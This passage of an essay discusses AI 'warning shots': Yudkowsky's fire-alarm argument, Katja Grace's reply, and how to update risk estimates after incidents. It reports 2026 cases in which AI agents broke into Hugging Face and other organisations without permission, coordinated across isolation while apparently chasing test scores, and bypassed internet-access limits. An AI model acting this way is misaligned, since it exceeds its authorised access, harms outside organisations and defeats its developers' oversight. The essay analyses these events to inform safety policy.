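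Otto does suggest a standard for general AI systems. A developer could go ahead if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.0016% a year, just within the limit. The concerned group's 20% is about 0.3% a year, roughly 150 times the limit. The comparison is rough, because those estimates cover all AI systems together and losing control of one wouldn't always end in catastrophe. Still, a regulator applying Otto's limit would face much the same disagreement that the study's participants failed to resolve in eight weeks of argument.

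Politicians may also take AGI seriously without wanting to stop it. Otto hoped that Donald Trump's concern about AI would help the treaty, but another commenter replied that Trump's circle mainly wanted the United States to build AGI before China. Otto agreed that this was a danger, but thought that leaders who had at least noticed how powerful AGI could be might be easier to persuade than those who hadn't.

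## How to respond when a warning comes

An if-then commitment has no effect until people agree that its condition has been met. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that with AGI, people won't agree in time. The events of 2026 are the first large test of that argument.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they watch how others react, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

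Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but it doesn't create the same shared knowledge. He expects many signs of AGI before it arrives but nothing that works like an alarm, because people will be able to argue about every sign.

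He adds that inventions can look distant even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people who know most can't see an invention coming, other people's estimates of how far away it is are even less reliable.

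Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles like Etzioni's question about his trophy. That forecast seems to have held, but not for much longer than the two years, since *WinoGrande* reported the 90.1% score in late 2019.

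The historical cases prove less than they seem to. Suppose an invention arrives when someone rolls a 1 on a twenty-sided die. Before every roll, the correct forecast is that it will take 20 rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. Wright may have reasoned well and still been surprised. Yudkowsky also chose inventors who were too pessimistic, although he acknowledges that other people said "decades" when it really was decades. The cases do show that "it feels far away" is a poor reason to postpone preparation, because the feeling may last until shortly before the event.

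### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms may be wrong even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment that also had an alarm ringing, the person on their own got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

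She thinks that when alarms do get people out, it is often because the noise wakes them or is unbearable, or because a building manager or fire brigade backs the alarm with their authority. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people also leave because schools have drilled them since childhood. All of these reasons depend on arrangements that somebody made before the fire.

Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger by gradually becoming more concerned. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each worried person makes it easier for the next to speak. She gives the ozone layer as an example. Some scientists were already investigating when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about genetic engineering also began with a few people and led to the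 Asilomar conference, even though other scientists opposed them until the end.

Grace also questions what the smoke experiment shows. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that stayed were right about the danger. The students who had stayed said they had taken it for steam or smog, and didn't mention fear of looking silly. Yudkowsky could reply that people often misunderstand their own motives, and Grace grants that someone who wanted to avoid seeming scared might look for a harmless explanation.

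Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of AGI itself would convince everyone, and so far he has been right. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump called the fears a hoax and LeCun blamed the sandboxes. But Yudkowsky also expected people to stay about as uncertain, and to find worry nearly as awkward, until very near the end. By September 2026 the heads of rival companies were publicly calling for slower progress, which looks more like the gradual escalation Grace described, though Yudkowsky could answer that the end is now very near.

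Grace wrote that escalation "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late. The fire-alarm argument therefore survives only as a warning about speed. Concern can grow without an alarm, but nobody has shown that it grows quickly enough.

### Evidence of danger and a reason to act

A warning shot changes the risk estimate because it is evidence of danger and may also prompt people to reduce that danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. They think a certain kind of incident has a 60% chance of happening by the end of next year if a catastrophe is coming, and a 30% chance if it isn't.

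1. The incident happens. Since it was twice as likely if catastrophe is coming, the odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the estimate rises to 18%.
2. Governments and companies respond with measures that nobody had expected, and these remove half of the risk. The estimate falls to 9%.

The person ends up slightly less worried than before the incident, even though it was bad news. To bring the estimate from 18% back to 10%, the response has to remove about 45% of the risk. If it removes only a tenth, the estimate stays above 16%. An expected response doesn't lower the estimate, because a careful forecaster has already included it in the 18%.

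Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Someone who regards an incident only as evidence will never be reassured by a good response. But thinking only about the response may lead people to start hoping for a disaster, which Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly advise against.

### Do people learn from shocks?

Aviation is the best example of people responding well to warnings. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the US regulator investigates every crash so thoroughly that it keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They think this works only because engineers understand aeroplanes well enough to find the cause of a crash.

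The record on pandemics is worse. Governments have left dangerous virus research largely unrestricted and have done surprisingly little since COVID to stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage or clean the air in buildings. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, by writers who favour halting frontier AI, cites this as evidence that enormous harm doesn't guarantee a sensible response.

A shock can also produce a strong response to the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in governments around the world were ready beforehand.

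The LessWrong analysis describes what an event needs to provoke effective action. An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and shocking, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped, just as scientists still dispute where COVID came from. People would also want AI to help develop treatments, so the disaster could speed up AI development.

Cyberattacks seem to draw attention more for disrupting daily life than for their technical seriousness. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the White House got involved because of the shortages. An attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

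The analysis leaves rogue AI for later work, but most of its tests are easy to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face.

| What a useful warning needs | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|
| There is still time to act | Probably, though nobody knows how much |
| It shocks people | Weakly, since daily life went on as before |
| It is sudden | Yes, the attack lasted three days |
| It is unexpected | Partly, since AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory tests |
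| People blame AI | Partly, since OpenAI traced the attack to its agents but some researchers blamed ordinary security failures |
| It turns people against faster development | Partly, among company leaders more than in the White House |
| A response is ready | Partly, since companies could pause but no law made them |

The break-in was therefore a stronger warning than a laboratory test but a much weaker one than a disaster that killed people. The analysis counts a warning as successful only if it leads to action against superintelligence, though it says many smaller steps might eventually add up to effective control. Someone who wants better sandboxes and outside audits will judge the break-in's effects more favourably.

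### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test would score them.

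Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. So agents from at least two leading developers had reached real systems without permission, and the public learned of some of those breaches only months after they happened.

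### Who responded, and how

The companies acted first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

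On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

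In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. By 14 September, Trump had rejected new guardrails and said the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

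Staff at AI companies also signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes reservations about the letter from one person who sees about a 40% chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse. This person thought that preventing mass death was a more pressing reason to act than realising AI's potential. People with much lower estimates can support a slower pace too, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

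OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a broader pause than August's, covering all other training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. News came a week later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

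On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* appeared the same day. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so Trump could sign it and still refuse to slow AI down.

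The companies that signed the accord have since agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, explained why Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other staff. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if security hadn't improved enough by January. Hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible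 limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Some people thought this was still much too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

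### What the incidents caused

Much of this was under way before July. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and said in June that it would slow down if every rival did.

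When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He might well have written the essay even if the break-in had not happened. The incidents may still have made it easier for his competitors to agree with him in public, but nobody can check whether they did.

The link is clearest for the short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training and testing within weeks of discovering a problem, and OpenAI said in its report that the 20 September incident triggered its second pause. The accord also seems to reflect the incidents. According to CNA, its controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what had happened.

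Anthropic's delay in November is the weakest case. Amodei says no safety incident caused it, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, of more than a month, in its 26 October prospectus, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus said the delay was to better protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, so customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

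Unchecked claims deserve less weight than audited ones, but they aren't worthless. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

This record partly supports both sides of the argument about shocks. Two companies halted work on their best models, which was a substantial response. But Yudkowsky and Soares had said it wouldn't surprise them if people reacted to a clearer warning minimally or unseriously. Five months after the break-in, the main government response in the United States is a voluntary accord. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California took from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until September 2025 to pass a fairly light transparency law. At that pace, a binding law prompted by the break-in would arrive in 2029.

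The response in 2026 also depended on what was already in place. Companies knew how to stop a training run, and METR had people who could investigate one, but no comparable arrangement existed for requiring a pause by law. This supports the advice to prepare before a warning comes, whichever side is right about how well people learn.

### Writing the warning down first

Most people have no say over training runs or treaties, but they can control how they change their own minds. Grace recommends stating in advance what would make you act, so that you at least notice if your standards slip.

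1. Describe the event, set a deadline and decide who will judge whether it happened.
2. Estimate how likely the event is if catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the amount by which to multiply the odds.
3. Write down what you would do differently at the new estimate.
4. When something happens, compare it with the description before reading what other people make of it.
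5. Revise by the stated amount. If you depart from it, write down the fact that justifies the change.

Suppose the person at 10% had done this in June 2026, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

| Event | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into an outside organisation without permission | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Agents keep running for a month while their developer tries to stop them | 10% | 2% | 5 |

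The first event happened in July, so the estimate should have risen to 18%. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, which is well short of the second event. If nothing like the second event happens by the deadline, the estimate should fall slightly, to 17%. If neither event had happened, it would have fallen to about 6%. These percentages are guesses, but anyone who writes them down can't quietly change them afterwards.

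The third step matters because a higher estimate doesn't by itself determine what someone should do. To find out what is holding a person back, Yudkowsky suggests they imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate and agrees on the right policy at that level of risk. If they would then act without hesitation, their reluctance has more to do with other people's opinions than with the evidence.

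#### How explaining away shows

Someone who had written the table above might say in August that the break-in was merely a security failure. That amounts to changing the multiplier from 2 to 1 after seeing the result. The details of the break-in could justify the change. For example, METR found that the attack seemed aimed at the scoring of a test, which might reassure someone who had feared a bid for power.

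A person is explaining an event away if they would have found a harmless explanation for the opposite details too. For example, they would have been no more worried if METR had found that the agents were seeking money or computing power. Another sign is a new excuse for every incident. One badly sealed test may be bad luck, but a person who expected such failures to be rare should be surprised when a second company reports several.

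#### How overreaction shows

Overreaction often comes from counting the same evidence more than once. Someone might double the odds after the Hugging Face incident, again after Anthropic's breaches and again after the incident with the government websites, going from 10% to 47%. That is correct only if each incident is independent evidence. If all three mainly show that companies were testing agents in badly sealed environments, the second and third add little, and the estimate should stay much closer to 18%, the result of a single doubling.

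News coverage makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood all published reports about Hugging Face on the same day in August, but they were describing one attack. Reassuring news can also be counted twice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay on 30 November that a reader of the October prospectus should already have taken into account.

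Another sign is a demand for drastic action that nobody has thought through. In April 2022, *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound a general alarm. The writer soon retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived", said it had lacked clear goals, and admitted to venting exasperation at recent news. But the writer retracted only the call for an alarm and stood by the forecast about AGI. A person can be right to revise a belief and still choose a bad response, so it helps to write the two down separately.

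The same discipline applies to good news. Someone who lowered their estimate from 18% to 16% because of the White House accord should decide now how much of that reduction to reverse if the companies have no external auditors by 31 December or no minimum controls a month later.
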